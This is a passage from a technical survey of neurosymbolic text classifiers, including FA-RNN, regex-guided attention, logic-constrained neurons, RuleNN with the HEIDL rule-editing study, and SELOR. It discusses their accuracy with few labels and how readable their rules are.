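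A recurrent network also updates a list of numbers at each word, so the automaton is a small recurrent network, except that its weights come from a pattern a person wrote rather than from training.

### From the automaton to FA-RNN

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Cold-Start and Interpretability*, turn this observation into a text classifier called FA-RNN. They first stack the matrices for all words into a three-dimensional array, or tensor. With 100 states and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the tensor would hold 100 million numbers, far more than an ordinary recurrent network needs. They therefore approximate it with three smaller tables. One gives each word a list v of r numbers, and the other two, D₁ and D₂, translate from states to such lists and back. If h is the state vector, the update becomes

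> new h = ((h D₁) ∘ v) D₂ᵀ

where ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. With r = 150, the example needs about 1.5 million numbers. For an automaton with 100 states, the approximation error stayed within 1% once r reached 100.

The list v is a word embedding that reflects only the word's role in the patterns. Neither "reimbursement" nor "kettle" occurs in the refund pattern, so they have the same v. The next step adds GloVe embeddings, which are similar for words that occur in similar contexts. A matrix G converts a word's GloVe embedding u into r numbers, and the update then uses βv + (1 − β)uG instead of v. Jiang and colleagues choose the starting values of G so that uG is as close as possible to v. The network therefore begins as an approximate copy of the patterns. It can also include up to 30 spare states, which have no connections to the others until training creates some.

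A real system has many patterns and rules for combining them, such as "if pattern 3 or pattern 8 matches and pattern 5 does not, the text is a complaint". A final layer computes these rules with the Łukasiewicz formulas and produces a score for each class. FA-RNN is then trained on labelled texts like any other network. Training updates D₁, D₂, G and the final layer, but normally keeps v fixed because updating it did not help.

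### Accuracy with no labels, few labels and all labels

The experiments used three datasets. ATIS contains questions about air travel in 26 classes, QC contains general questions in six classes by the kind of answer they call for, and SMS contains spam and non-spam text messages. The training sets contain 3,982, 4,965 and 4,502 texts respectively. The hand-written patterns alone were 87.0% accurate on ATIS, 64.4% on QC and 93.2% on SMS. The table compares FA-RNN with a BiGRU, a common recurrent network that reads in both directions, and with a BiGRU that receives the pattern matches as extra inputs. The figures are averages of four runs.

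| Dataset | Classifier | No labels | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | FA-RNN | 86.5 | 90.4 | 90.8 | 96.5 |
| | BiGRU | 9.9 | 70.7 | 88.4 | 96.8 |
| | BiGRU with matches | 1.3 | 82.8 | 90.0 | 96.6 |
| QC | FA-RNN | 62.0 | 67.8 | 79.6 | 91.3 |
| | BiGRU | 17.7 | 62.7 | 80.1 | 91.5 |
| | BiGRU with matches | 18.8 | 66.3 | 80.3 | 92.0 |
| SMS | FA-RNN | 93.0 | 93.1 | 96.8 | 98.8 |
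| | BiGRU | 53.0 | 89.6 | 96.0 | 98.4 |
| | BiGRU with matches | 11.9 | 91.0 | 96.8 | 98.6 |

FA-RNN has a large advantage with no training labels and a smaller one with 1% of them (40 to 50 texts), but on QC the advantage is gone by 10%. The BiGRU probably learned even less than its 70.7% on ATIS suggests, because two of the other networks scored exactly 70.77% in every run, as they would if they gave every question the most common label.

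FA-RNN has a clear lead at 1% only on ATIS, where the best of the many rival networks reached 85.0%. On QC, a one-directional network that used the pattern matches both as inputs and as corrections to its output scored 69.4%, slightly more than FA-RNN. On SMS, a similar network scored 94.0%, and FA-RNN's results varied by about three points from run to run. The no-labels column also somewhat overstates FA-RNN's advantage. When Jiang and colleagues used the patterns to label the training texts and trained a BiGRU on the result, it matched FA-RNN without any human labels. This method requires unlabelled texts, which FA-RNN does not need. They did not then train these networks on a few human labels, although that would have been a closer comparison for the 1% column.

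The patterns remain useful as a starting point even when the network trains on all the labels. An FA-RNN started from random weights reached 80.6% on QC, compared with 91.3% when started from the patterns.

### What the trained network keeps of its patterns

Before training, a reader can tell what FA-RNN does from its patterns, apart from small approximation errors. Training then changes the weights without keeping them near 0 and 1. To recover readable expressions, Jiang and colleagues multiply the three tables back into a full tensor, set every entry above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, and round the final layer. The result is an ordinary automaton again, with rules for combining the matches.

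Converting the trained network back into regular expressions loses much of what it learned. On ATIS, training raised accuracy from the original patterns' 87.0% to 96.5%, but the recovered expressions scored 87.45%, keeping less than half a point of the 9.5-point gain. They kept more of the gain on QC, where they scored 73.6%, 9.2 points above the original patterns but 17.7 below the network. On SMS, they scored 1.2 points below the original hand-written patterns.

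Jiang and colleagues report the accuracy of the recovered expressions but not their fidelity, though the accuracy figures limit what the fidelity can be. If the network is right on 91.3% of QC questions and the expressions on 73.6%, the two must disagree on at least 17.7%. Fidelity on QC is therefore between about 65% and 82%. The same reasoning gives a range of 84% to 91% on ATIS. An operator who read the recovered QC expressions would be misled about at least one in six of the network's decisions.

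The recovered expressions can also be hard to read. One for questions about aircraft types had added "jet" and "737", which are sensible and quick to check. But it also contained one step that any of 787 different words could trigger, and another that any of 796 could.

FA-RNN has a practical advantage over a distilled network because an operator can add a pattern without retraining, by attaching the new pattern's tables to the existing ones. Removing a pattern can leave some of its states behind, because training can link states that began in separate patterns and the removal procedure keeps any state that another pattern can reach.

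### Three places to use a pattern's result

FA-RNN replaces the whole network. The earlier *Marrying Up Regular Expressions with Neural Networks* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2018) kept an ordinary recurrent network and connected regular expressions to it at three points. It also used ATIS, in a version with 18 classes, for which a paid annotator wrote 54 patterns in about an hour and a half.

The simplest option is to use regular expression matches as input features. If a question matches the pattern for "flight", the network receives an embedding for "flight" just before its final layer. Another option is to add a learned amount to the output score of every class whose pattern matches.

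The remaining option uses the words inside the pattern to guide the network's attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight and represents the sentence as the weighted sum of its word vectors. If a question matches the pattern "flights from", an extra term in the training loss pushes the weights for the class "flight" towards those two words. Each class also has a second set of weights for evidence against it, guided by the patterns for the other classes. After training, the network can run without the patterns.

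| Use of the patterns | 5 examples per class | 10 | 20 | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 64.6 | 80.5 | 98.8 |
| Input features | 63.7 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 97.7 |
| Output correction | 58.7 | 77.8 | 89.3 | 98.8 |
| Attention guidance | 75.4 | 85.4 | 88.8 | 99.0 |
| Hu and colleagues' distillation | 56.2 | 68.4 | 84.1 | 98.8 |

Attention guidance clearly works best with five or ten examples per class. With 20, output correction is about as accurate. Output correction does badly with five, probably because the network has too little data to learn how much to trust each class's patterns. With all the data, features make the network slightly worse, and attention guidance helps it answer two more of the 893 test questions correctly.

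The patterns alone were 69.0% accurate, so with five examples per class, only attention guidance did better than the patterns. This comparison somewhat favours the patterns, because the annotator developed them on the 20-example training set, while the networks trained on only five examples per class. The gains also depend on which classes lack examples. When Luo and colleagues gave the three most common classes 300 examples each and the others five, the plain network reached 91.7% and the network with attention guidance reached 92.1%.

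The ranking changed on a related task, marking words such as departure cities in a question. Attention guidance did not help, and input features were the best method when there were few training examples. The label for "Boston" depends mostly on the word itself, and a feature can mark it as a city.

With guided attention, one can print the weights and see that "flights from" got most of them, but this doesn't establish that those words decided the label. The recurrent layers have already mixed information about the rest of the sentence into each word's vector.

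### Logical constraints on single neurons

Li and Srikumar (2019), in *Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic*, change individual neurons instead. They start from a network in which some neurons have a known meaning, for example "word 3 of one sentence corresponds to word 5 of the other". A rule can then link these neurons. Normally a neuron computes y = g(Wx), where x is its input, W its weights and g a function such as the sigmoid. For a rule "if Z then Y", the neuron for Y instead computes

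> y = g(Wx + ρ d(z))

Here z contains the values of the neurons in the condition, and d(z) is the condition's truth value under the Łukasiewicz formulas. If the rule's conclusion is "not Y", d changes sign. The number ρ sets the rule's strength. Li and Srikumar choose it by trying several values, so the network has no new weights to learn.

Suppose Wx is −1, so the neuron would normally output 0.27. The condition is an AND of two parts with values 0.9 and 0.8, so d is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. With ρ = 2, the input to the sigmoid rises to 0.4 and the output to 0.60. If the second part were only 0.1, d would be 0 and the output would stay at 0.27. In general, the rule multiplies the odds of Y by e^(ρd). Unlike a distilled rule, it is part of every prediction, but the learned weights can still outweigh it.

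The method only works if the network computes a rule's condition before its conclusion, because otherwise the calculation would be circular. Rewriting "if B then A" as "if not A then not B" sometimes gets around this. *LogicMP* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later proposed a layer for constraints that link many outputs. The layer repeatedly adjusts each output's probability based on the others.

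The main test for classification was natural language inference. Given two sentences, the network decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The network aligns the words of the two sentences through attention and then picks a label. Li and Srikumar tried three rules:

- **Related words:** if ConceptNet, a public database of word relations, lists two words as related, align them.
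- **Cautious version:** align them if they are related and the network's own attention already favours the pair.
- **Unmatched word:** if a content word in the second sentence has no partner in the first, the label is not "implies".

These rules are fully first-order because "for all" and "there exists" range over the words of a sentence. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three runs, when training on different shares of the roughly 549,000 training pairs.

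| Training data | No rule | Related words | Cautious version | Unmatched word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61.2 | 64.9 | 63.9 | 62.5 |
| 2% | 66.5 | 70.5 | 69.8 | 67.9 |
| 5% | 73.4 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 74.0 |
| 10% | 78.9 | 80.1 | 80.4 | 79.3 |
| 100% | 87.1 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

With 1% of the training data, the related-words rule adds 3.7 points, while doubling the data adds 5.3. With all the data, the rule adds nothing. Even 1% is about 5,500 pairs, more than the whole ATIS training set, so "few labels" means something different here. Li and Srikumar looked at examples and found many exceptions to the unmatched-word rule, but it still helps a little with up to 10% of the data.

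The two alignment rules do not mention the labels. A reader who knows these rules can predict that the network will tend to align "guitar" with "instrument", but not how the later layers will use that alignment. The unmatched-word rule concerns a label and would be the most useful of the three for a person checking a decision, but it was also the least accurate.

### Do pretrained language models still need the help?

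The networks described so far learned most of their task from the labelled data and used, at most, pretrained embeddings for single words. A pretrained language model already contains much of what a pattern or a database of related words could add. Li and Srikumar's results offer some evidence for this. On a reading comprehension task with 10% of the data, the related-words rule added 4.0 points to a network with ordinary embeddings, but only 1.2 to the same network with ELMo.

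*Neuralizing Regular Expressions for Slot Filling*, by Jiang, Jin and Tu (2021), combines an automaton-based network with BERT to label words in requests to voice assistants. Scores are F1, calculated from precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). With ten training sentences, the combination scored 52.4 and BERT alone 24.8. With 50 sentences the scores were 52.5 and 47.7, and with 10% of the data, about 1,300 sentences, they were 89.1 and 89.6. The regular expressions alone scored 52.0, so the combination learned almost nothing from the first 50 sentences. On the ATIS dataset, the combination already scored lower than BERT alone with 50 examples.

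Adding regular expressions to BERT improved topic classification at an insurance company with a few hundred labeled surveys. Liao, Murtaza and colleagues (2023), in *Regex-augmented Domain Transfer Topic Classification based on a Pre-trained Language Model*, trained BERT on 379 customer surveys with 27 possible topics and gave it the matches of one regular expression per topic as extra input. F1, weighted by how common each topic is, was 0.58 for the expressions alone, 0.53 for BERT alone and 0.64 for the two together. The two complemented each other because the expressions were more precise and BERT had better recall. However, regular expressions could easily classify 127 of the 162 test surveys. The company's real traffic has a similar mix, but the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

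More recent work mostly addresses other questions. In *NASP-T*, Al Machot and Al Machot (2025) trained DistilBERT to assign several labels at once to aviation incident reports, with soft rules such as "if engine failure, then emergency landing". The loss grows whenever the first label's probability exceeds the second's. On 7,077 test reports, the number of broken rules fell from 323 to 44. They report improved F1 in the abstract, but DistilBERT's F1 over all labels stayed at 0.632. The result is still useful if consistent labels matter in themselves, though the model was trained on the full dataset rather than on a few labelled examples.

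A larger model, DeBERTa, broke no rules when the rule term was strong, but its F1 averaged over the labels dropped from 0.448 to about 0.07. It probably satisfied the rules by no longer predicting their conditions, a shortcut that a soft "if-then" allows. Some of the rules are also doubtful. When a training report had a rule's first label but not its second, Al Machot and Al Machot added a copy with the second label added, which contradicts the original label.

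*Prototype-Rule Neurosymbolic Regularization for Rank-Constrained Tensor Neural Networks under Label Scarcity* (2026) varies the number of labels, but for remote-sensing images. The effect of its rules ranged from a gain of 8.8 points on one dataset to a loss of 0.6 on another, and did not grow steadily as labels became scarcer. This gives some reason to doubt that rules always help most when labels are scarcest.

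For text, the evidence on pretrained models with few labels therefore still comes mainly from 2021 and 2023 studies that used BERT. None of these studies compares building patterns into a network with giving a large language model the same patterns or class definitions in its prompt, which would also work without training labels. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to combine language models with rules, includes using rules to shape a model's training. The evidence it lists is one demonstration run, with no measurements.

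## Learning first-order rules for sentences in legal contracts

In the methods described so far, people wrote the rules and training determined how closely the network followed them. RuleNN learns the rules themselves from labelled sentences, and a person can then read, edit and use them without the network. In *Learning Explainable Linguistic Expressions with Neural Inductive Logic Programming for Sentence Classification*, Sen, Danilevsky and colleagues (2020) tested RuleNN mainly on legal contracts, where a reviewer may need to find every sentence about a topic such as liability or how the parties must communicate.

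### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming (ILP), a field that Stephen Muggleton founded in 1991, studies how to learn logical rules from examples. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) illustrates it with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. An ILP system receives background facts (Alice and Bob build Lego for a living, Alice and Claire enjoy Lego), positive examples (Alice) and negative examples (Bob, Claire and Dave). It searches for rules that, together with the facts, imply as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. Here it could find that anyone who builds Lego for a living and enjoys Lego is happy.

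Without restrictions, there are infinitely many possible rules, so every ILP system limits their form. RuleNN allows only rules of the type "there is a verb in the sentence for which all of these atoms hold", with at most four atoms.

According to the survey *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, William Cohen compared first-order rules for text with rules without variables in 1995 and found that the first-order rules had only modest benefits. How much first-order rules help depends largely on the facts they can refer to, and RuleNN gets its facts from a fairly detailed analysis of each sentence.

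### From a sentence to a table of atoms

The analysis is semantic role labelling, which works out who did what to whom. Jindal, Rademaker and colleagues (2022), in *PriMeSRL-Eval*, divide it into four steps: find the verbs (or other words that express an action), choose the sense of each, find the phrases that belong to it, and label each phrase with a role. The labels come from PropBank, a collection of annotated text described in *The Proposition Bank* (Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury, 2005). For "break" as in breaking an object, A0 is the breaker, A1 the thing broken and A2 the instrument. Details such as time, place and manner get labels that begin with ArgM.

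Sen and colleagues give the example "Notices may be transmitted electronically, by registered mail". The parser finds two actions, "transmit" and "register". For "transmit", the A1 is "notices" and "electronically" is an ArgM.

RuleNN then looks these words up in dictionaries, which are short lists of related words. One dictionary contains "inform", "notify" and "transmit", and another contains "notice" and "communication". Each combination of a role and a dictionary gives an atom, which is true or false for each action:

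| Action | The verb is in {inform, notify, transmit} | The A1 is in {notice, communication} |
|---|---|---|
| transmit | 1 | 1 |
| register | 0 | 0 |

Further atoms describe grammar, such as whether the verb is passive or in the future tense. A rule for the label "communication" can now combine the two atoms in the table:

> ∀s: IF ∃a (a is an action in s AND the verb of a is in {inform, notify, transmit} AND the A1 of a is in {notice, communication}), THEN s is about communication.

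The rule holds because of "transmit", and a reader can see that "register" played no part.

### How the network chooses atoms

A rule in RuleNN has a fixed number of slots, each meant to hold one atom. Each slot has a weight for every available atom, and softmax makes these weights positive and sum to 1. For a given action, the slot's value is the sum of the weights of the atoms that are true. Training increases the weights of atoms that help predict the label. If one weight reaches nearly 1, the slot in effect holds only that atom.

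For each action, the network multiplies the values of a rule's slots to get a soft AND. It then takes the maximum over the actions in the sentence, which stands for "there exists", and the maximum over all the rules, which stands for OR.

This example uses the sentence "The supplier shall transmit all notices by email, and late invoices may be paid by card" and only three atoms: V (the verb is in the first dictionary), N (the A1 is in the second dictionary) and P (the verb is passive). The rule has two slots. The illustrative weights for V, N and P are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in slot 1, and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in slot 2.

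| Action | V | N | P | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| transmit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| pay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The rule's score for the sentence is 0.72, the larger product. If another rule scores 0.30, the final score is still 0.72.

The sentence "The supplier shall transmit the drawings, and the buyer shall store all notices" contains both "transmit" and "notices", so a rule that only checked for those words would match it. In RuleNN, both atoms have to hold for the same action. Only V holds for "transmit" and only N for "store", so the products are 0.08 and 0.07, and the sentence scores 0.08.

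In the main experiments, the network learned 50 rules with four slots each. Because taking the maximum score passes the training signal only to the highest-scoring rule, the network randomly switches off rules during training so that others are also trained.

### Reading off the rules

RuleNN turns the trained network into ordinary logic by going through every way of picking one atom per slot and multiplying the weights of the picked atoms. It keeps a combination if the product is above zero and the combination holds for at least one training example. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so in practice "zero" must mean a weight too small to matter numerically.

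In the example, "V and N" has a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and "V and P" has a weight of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The weights of the nine combinations add up to 1, and an action's score is the total weight of the combinations that hold for it. For "transmit", these are "V and N" (0.56), "N and V" (0.01), "V and V" (0.08) and "N and N" (0.07), which again add up to 0.72.

The crisp rules no longer have these weights. For example, picking P in both slots gives the rule "if the sentence has a passive verb, it is about communication". This combination adds only 0.02 to a score in the network, but the crisp rule would label every sentence with a passive verb as communication. Joining all the extracted rules with OR therefore doesn't reproduce the network, and someone has to select the sensible ones.

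Listing the combinations also takes more computation as rules get longer, because each additional slot multiplies their number by the number of atoms. With the 39 atoms that Sen and colleagues had for "communication", four slots give about 2.3 million combinations per rule. With 117 atoms, the most for any contract label, they give about 187 million. Sen and colleagues accept the extra computation because long rules are hard to read anyway. Training avoids it because the network needs only one weight per atom and slot, or 7,800 for "communication".

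The extracted rules mostly use sensible evidence. One requires a verb such as "notify" with an ArgM such as "immediately" or "electronically", and another requires a passive verb whose A1 contains "notice" or "communication". BoostSRL, an older rule learner, instead produced a rule that labels a sentence as communication if it has an imperative verb and a present participle. That rule is just as easy to read but has no obvious connection with communication.

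### Results on contracts and questions

The contract data contains 28,174 training sentences and 1,259 test sentences. Sen and colleagues classified the sentences separately for each of nine labels. IBM is a party to all the training contracts, whereas the test contracts come from a wider range of companies. The other dataset, TREC, has 5,301 training questions and 497 test questions, grouped into six classes by the kind of answer they call for.

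The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for RuleNN, two other rule learners and a BiLSTM (a recurrent network similar to the BiGRU). The BiLSTM figures include the variation Sen and colleagues found when they changed the network's size.

| Label | BoostSRL | NeuralLP | RuleNN | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contracts** | | | | |
| Warranties | 0.183 | 0.537 | 0.685 | 0.805 ± 0.010 |
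| Scope of work | 0.015 | 0.438 | 0.658 | 0.689 ± 0.030 |
| Dispute resolution | 0.021 | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.807 ± 0.030 |
| Intellectual property | 0.148 | 0.550 | 0.844 | 0.787 ± 0.050 |
| Communication | 0.545 | 0.574 | 0.788 | 0.653 ± 0.020 |
| Pricing and taxes | 0.269 | 0.516 | 0.813 | 0.802 ± 0.030 |
| Term and termination | 0.591 | 0.560 | 0.837 | 0.846 ± 0.020 |
| Payment and billing | 0.192 | 0.533 | 0.819 | 0.786 ± 0.010 |
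| Liability | 0.205 | 0.464 | 0.750 | 0.741 ± 0.070 |
| **TREC questions** | | | | |
| Location | 0.835 | 0.470 | 0.904 | 0.998 ± 0.001 |
| Human | 0.927 | 0.558 | 0.912 | 0.999 ± 0.000 |
| Number | 0.756 | 0.497 | 0.856 | 0.996 ± 0.004 |
| Entity | 0.425 | 0.576 | 0.745 | 0.957 ± 0.020 |
| Description | 0.519 | 0.437 | 0.789 | 0.995 ± 0.003 |
| Abbreviation | 0.735 | 0.443 | 0.774 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |

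RuleNN clearly beats the other rule learners on contracts. Metagol, a traditional ILP system, searches for rules that fit every example and found none. A version of Metagol that tolerates errors scored at most 0.38 on any contract label. LSM had not finished after five days. NeuralLP came closest to RuleNN on most contract labels, although it was designed to predict links in databases of facts and its rules have a different form.

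RuleNN scores higher than the BiLSTM's average on six contract labels. Sen and colleagues count four of these as better results for RuleNN; on the other two, "pricing and taxes" and "liability", the difference is within the BiLSTM's variation. RuleNN's largest lead is on "communication", the label used in the user study below. On TREC, the BiLSTM scores higher on all six labels, mostly by a wide margin.

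Sen and colleagues attribute the difference to the training and test contracts coming from different companies. They argue that the BiLSTM, with at least 400,000 weights, fits the wording of IBM's contracts too closely. TREC has no such shift, and its questions are short, averaging 1.3 actions compared with 3.75 in a contract sentence. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test on unseen IBM contracts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing companies.

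The datasets also differ in their dictionaries. People wrote the contract dictionaries by hand, while a program built the TREC dictionaries from words in the training questions. A hand-written dictionary can include words that outside companies use but IBM does not, and the BiLSTM received no dictionaries. However, the dictionaries can't explain the whole result, because MINet, a neural network that received the same atoms as RuleNN, scored only 0.58 on "communication" and less than 0.35 on seven of the other eight labels.

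### Four data scientists and 188 rules

RuleNN produced 188 crisp rules for "communication", too many to check quickly. Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019) built *HEIDL*, an interface for sorting through them. Users can rank the rules by precision or recall on the training sentences and filter them by atom. For each rule, HEIDL displays up to four sentences that the rule labels correctly and four that it labels wrongly, with the matching words highlighted. It also shows how much a rule would add to those the user has already approved. In a separate "playground", users can add atoms to a rule or remove them, and see which sentences it gains or loses.

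Four IBM data scientists used HEIDL for about half an hour each and kept roughly six to eight rules. They could also edit the rules. For example, one learned rule required the future tense and an A0 containing "notice" or "communication". Participants removed the tense requirement because present-tense sentences can also be about communication. This raised the rule's recall by 5% and left its precision at about 75%.

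Sen and colleagues then combined the rules of every group of three participants, labelling a sentence as communication if any rule in the combined set matched. Three of the four sets beat the BiLSTM by about 25% in F1. Yang and colleagues give more detailed results on the test contracts:

| Classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| All 188 rules, with their weights | 67% |
| Rules of all four participants combined | 55% |
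| Rules of three participants, average | 52% |
| BiLSTM | 44% |
| Best learned rules, without weights or editing | 41% |
| Rules of one participant, average | 32% |

People improved the unweighted rules from 41% to 55%, but the weighted rules scored 12 points higher than that without any human help. An operator can use either version. The short, unweighted version is much easier to follow because the rules on the screen decide every label, while labels from the weighted version depend on how 188 weights combine.

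The advantage over the BiLSTM also seems to come largely from one person. Yang and colleagues mention that one participant's rules subsumed the others' in every combination. If so, that person's rules alone would score about 55%, and the other three participants' rules would have to average only about 24% for the overall average to be 32%. The same assumption fits the results for groups of three. The three groups that include this person would score 55%, and the remaining group would score about 43%, just below the BiLSTM.

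Although the participants' rules were readable, they also performed worse on contracts from different companies. Each participant reached at least 75% precision and recall on the training contracts, but their average F1 on the test contracts was 32%.

The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the BiLSTM. F1 depends on the threshold at which a classifier assigns the label, and a threshold chosen on IBM contracts may work poorly on others. The BiLSTM in the 2020 paper has an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.65 for "communication", whereas a classifier whose F1 is at most 44% at every threshold can have an area of at most about 0.56. If both papers used essentially the same network, a better threshold would have raised its F1 above 44%.

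The study is small in other ways, with four participants, one label and 11 test contracts. The participants knew first-order logic, natural language processing and something about contracts, so lawyers without the technical training might find the rules harder to use. Because the participants could rewrite rules, the results reflect both how well they understood the learned rules and how well they write rules themselves. Yang and colleagues estimate that writing rules from scratch would take weeks, but no one in the study tried it.

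### Errors beneath the rule

A rule that mentions the A1 of "transmit" depends on the parser to identify the A1 correctly. In the sample sentence, Sen and colleagues list "registered mail" as the A0 of "transmit", meaning the one who transmits. This seems to be a mistake, since registered mail is the means of sending. It probably arose because "by" often introduces the agent of a passive verb. The mistake does no harm here because the rule doesn't test the A0, but other learned rules do. Correcting parser errors is outside the paper's scope.

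Such errors are still common. *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* (Youm, Jones and Dorr, 2026) reports F1 scores of 86% to 87.5% for parsers based on BERT and similar models. In *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the language model Llama 3 for the task. It scored 89.1% on news, the kind of text it was trained on, and 81.1% on other kinds of text. Contracts also differ from news, and in 2019 the Universal Proposition Banks project, which supplies role labels for IBM products, released a separate set of annotations for contracts.

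Published scores can also make parsers look better than they are. Jindal and colleagues point out that when a parser confuses "break" with "break in", it assigns roles with the right names but the wrong meanings, which the usual scoring still counts as correct. In their example "Yesterday, John bought a car", a parser that chooses the wrong sense of "buy" scores three out of three for its roles under a common scoring method, but only one out of three under theirs.

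By design, PropBank also doesn't record what a pronoun refers to. In "They must be sent by courier", the A1 is "they", even if "they" refers to notices mentioned in the previous sentence. A rule that looks for "notice" would miss the sentence, and a reader who saw only the rule would have no reason to expect this.

The dictionaries are easier to inspect than the parser because anyone can read a list of words. But a person chose the words before training, and RuleNN can't add any. If a contract uses "apprise" and the dictionary lacks it, no choice of weights will make that atom true. Sen and colleagues suggest learning rules and dictionaries together in future work. A follow-up, *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (2021), lets the network learn its versions of AND and OR along with the rules.

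### Later systems and comparisons

IBM uses rules of this kind in TECUS, a commercial product that customers have used since 2017. Agarwal, Chiticariu and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Development of an Enterprise-Grade Contract Understanding System*. Developers write its rules over semantic roles by hand, possibly with help from machine learning. IBM developed TECUS on its own procurement contracts and tested it on contracts from the web, where its F1 was 1.3 times that of a BiLSTM. Agarwal and colleagues also found that BiLSTM-based networks do well on contracts that resemble their training data and poorly on others, which supports Sen and colleagues' explanation.

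TECUS also makes parser errors easier to find. For each wrong label, an error analysis tool shows developers the rules that produced the label and the parser's output. They can record whether the fault lies in a rule, the human label or an earlier step such as converting the PDF. A developer can correct one rule without retraining the whole system. For one customer, recall rose from 25% to 68% between January and September, and precision from 60% to 74%. Most of the gain in recall came by July, when developers were using only other customers' feedback, and most of the gain in precision came after they began using this customer's feedback as well.

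*POTATO* (Kovács, Gémes and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool similar to HEIDL, in which people accept or edit suggested rules about the grammatical and semantic links between words. Its rules missed many cases, a common weakness of short, hand-checked rule sets. On Vienna's zoning documents, the rules had a precision of 0.9 but a recall of only 0.45. Twelve rules for finding medical treatments in text had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.32. Early experiments with ordinary machine learning on the zoning documents gave similar results, so using rules there seems to have sacrificed little accuracy.

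None of these comparisons on contracts includes a pretrained language model. The BiLSTM in the RuleNN experiments starts from GloVe embeddings, which date from 2014, and the TECUS experiments compare it only with a BiLSTM and two simpler classifiers, although BERT was already available. A pretrained model is trained on far more varied wording than IBM's contracts contain, so it would probably classify sentences from other companies' contracts more accurately. RuleNN's lead on four labels is therefore weak evidence that it would outperform a current model.

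## Producing a separate rule for each text

RuleNN learns one set of rules and applies it to every sentence. SELOR, a system by Lee and colleagues, instead composes a new rule for each text and predicts from that rule alone. For example, one restaurant review gets the rule "awful AND cold AND rude, therefore negative". SELOR is about as accurate as an ordinary neural classifier, and nobody has to write or maintain a list of rules. Its main weakness is that the network that chooses each rule is opaque.

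### Choosing a rule and composing one

*Deep Neural Networks Constrained by Decision Rules* (Okajima and Sadamasa, 2019) had already trained a network to select rules from a fixed list. This rule-constrained network (RCN) can take its list from a random forest, a collection of decision trees in which every path from top to bottom is an if-then rule. For each text, the network scores the rules and selects the highest-scoring one whose conditions the text meets. The label is the most common class among the training texts that meet the same conditions, so a person can check the rule by counting those texts in each class.

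SELOR builds rules without listing the possible ones in advance. It takes a network such as BERT and replaces the last layer, which normally turns BERT's representation of the text into class probabilities, with a small recurrent network that picks up to four atoms, one after another. In the text experiments, each atom is a statement that the text contains a certain word. The candidates are the 5,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as "the", and the recurrent network can pick only those that occur in the text. Four different words out of 5,000 can form about 26 trillion combinations, far too many to list.

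With x for the text, α for the condition of a rule and y for the label, the prediction is

> p(y|x) = Σ p(y|α) p(α|x), summed over all conditions α

Here p(α|x) is the probability that the network picks α for this text, and p(y|α) is the probability of the label among all texts that satisfy α. Suppose the network picks "amazing" with probability 0.7 and "friendly" with probability 0.3, and that 90% of texts with "amazing" and 80% of texts with "friendly" are positive. The sum is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87. A reader would have to look at every rule with a noticeable probability to follow that calculation. SELOR therefore uses one rule per text, so the prediction in this example is either 0.9 or 0.8.

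In general, the probability of a label could depend on both the rule and the text, written p(y|α, x). Lee and colleagues require p(y|α, x) = p(y|α), so that the text has no further influence on the label once the network has picked a rule. Without this constraint, the model could predict the label straight from the text and attach a rule that had little to do with that prediction. They accept that the constraint may reduce accuracy somewhat.

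### Confidence from matching examples

The simplest estimate of p(y|α) is the share of matching training texts that have the label. This share is unreliable when few texts match, so SELOR adjusts it:

> confidence = (matching examples with the label + β) / (matching examples + Kβ)

K is the number of classes, and β is a positive number that SELOR learns in training. With two classes and β = 1, if 20 training texts match a rule and 18 of them are positive, the confidence in "positive" is 19/22, or 0.86. If only two texts match, the confidence is lower, at 3/4, or 0.75, even though both are positive. A rule that matches no training texts gets 0.5. RCN uses nearly the same formula with a fixed constant.

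Counting matches for trillions of rules is impractical, so SELOR estimates the counts. Lee and colleagues sampled 10,000 rules of each length, counted their matches in the training data, and trained a second network to predict the counts and the shares from the atoms. They then froze this network and used its estimates to train the part of SELOR that picks atoms. The figures SELOR shows are therefore estimates, whereas RCN's come from actual counts.

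The difference probably matters most for rare rules. The sampling procedure kept only rules that matched more than 200 training texts. For a negative review of tacos, SELOR produced "lousy AND bad AND waited AND forever", which must match far fewer than 200 of the 56,000 training reviews. SELOR extrapolates the confidence of such a rule from more common ones. An operator who doubts the estimate can still count the matches for that one rule, which takes little time.

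### Training through a choice of words

Picking a word is an all-or-nothing choice, so, like ordinary logic, it provides no usable gradient. SELOR therefore uses straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The network scores every eligible word, adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so the network picks each word as often as its softmax probability implies. To compute the gradient, training treats the choice as a soft mixture of all the eligible words and works out how the confidence would change if one word's share of the mixture grew. This requires a network to estimate the confidence, because a gradient could not pass through a table of counts.

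The loss is the negative logarithm of the rule's confidence in the true label. For a positive review, a rule with 0.95 confidence in "positive" gives a loss of 0.05, an uninformative rule with 0.5 gives 0.69, and a rule with 0.1 gives 2.30. Training therefore pushes the network to select the words in each text that most strongly indicate the correct label. Many texts contain both positive and negative words, such as a review that praises the food and complains about the waiters. To select the right words in such a text, the network must first determine the overall sentiment, or do something equivalent.

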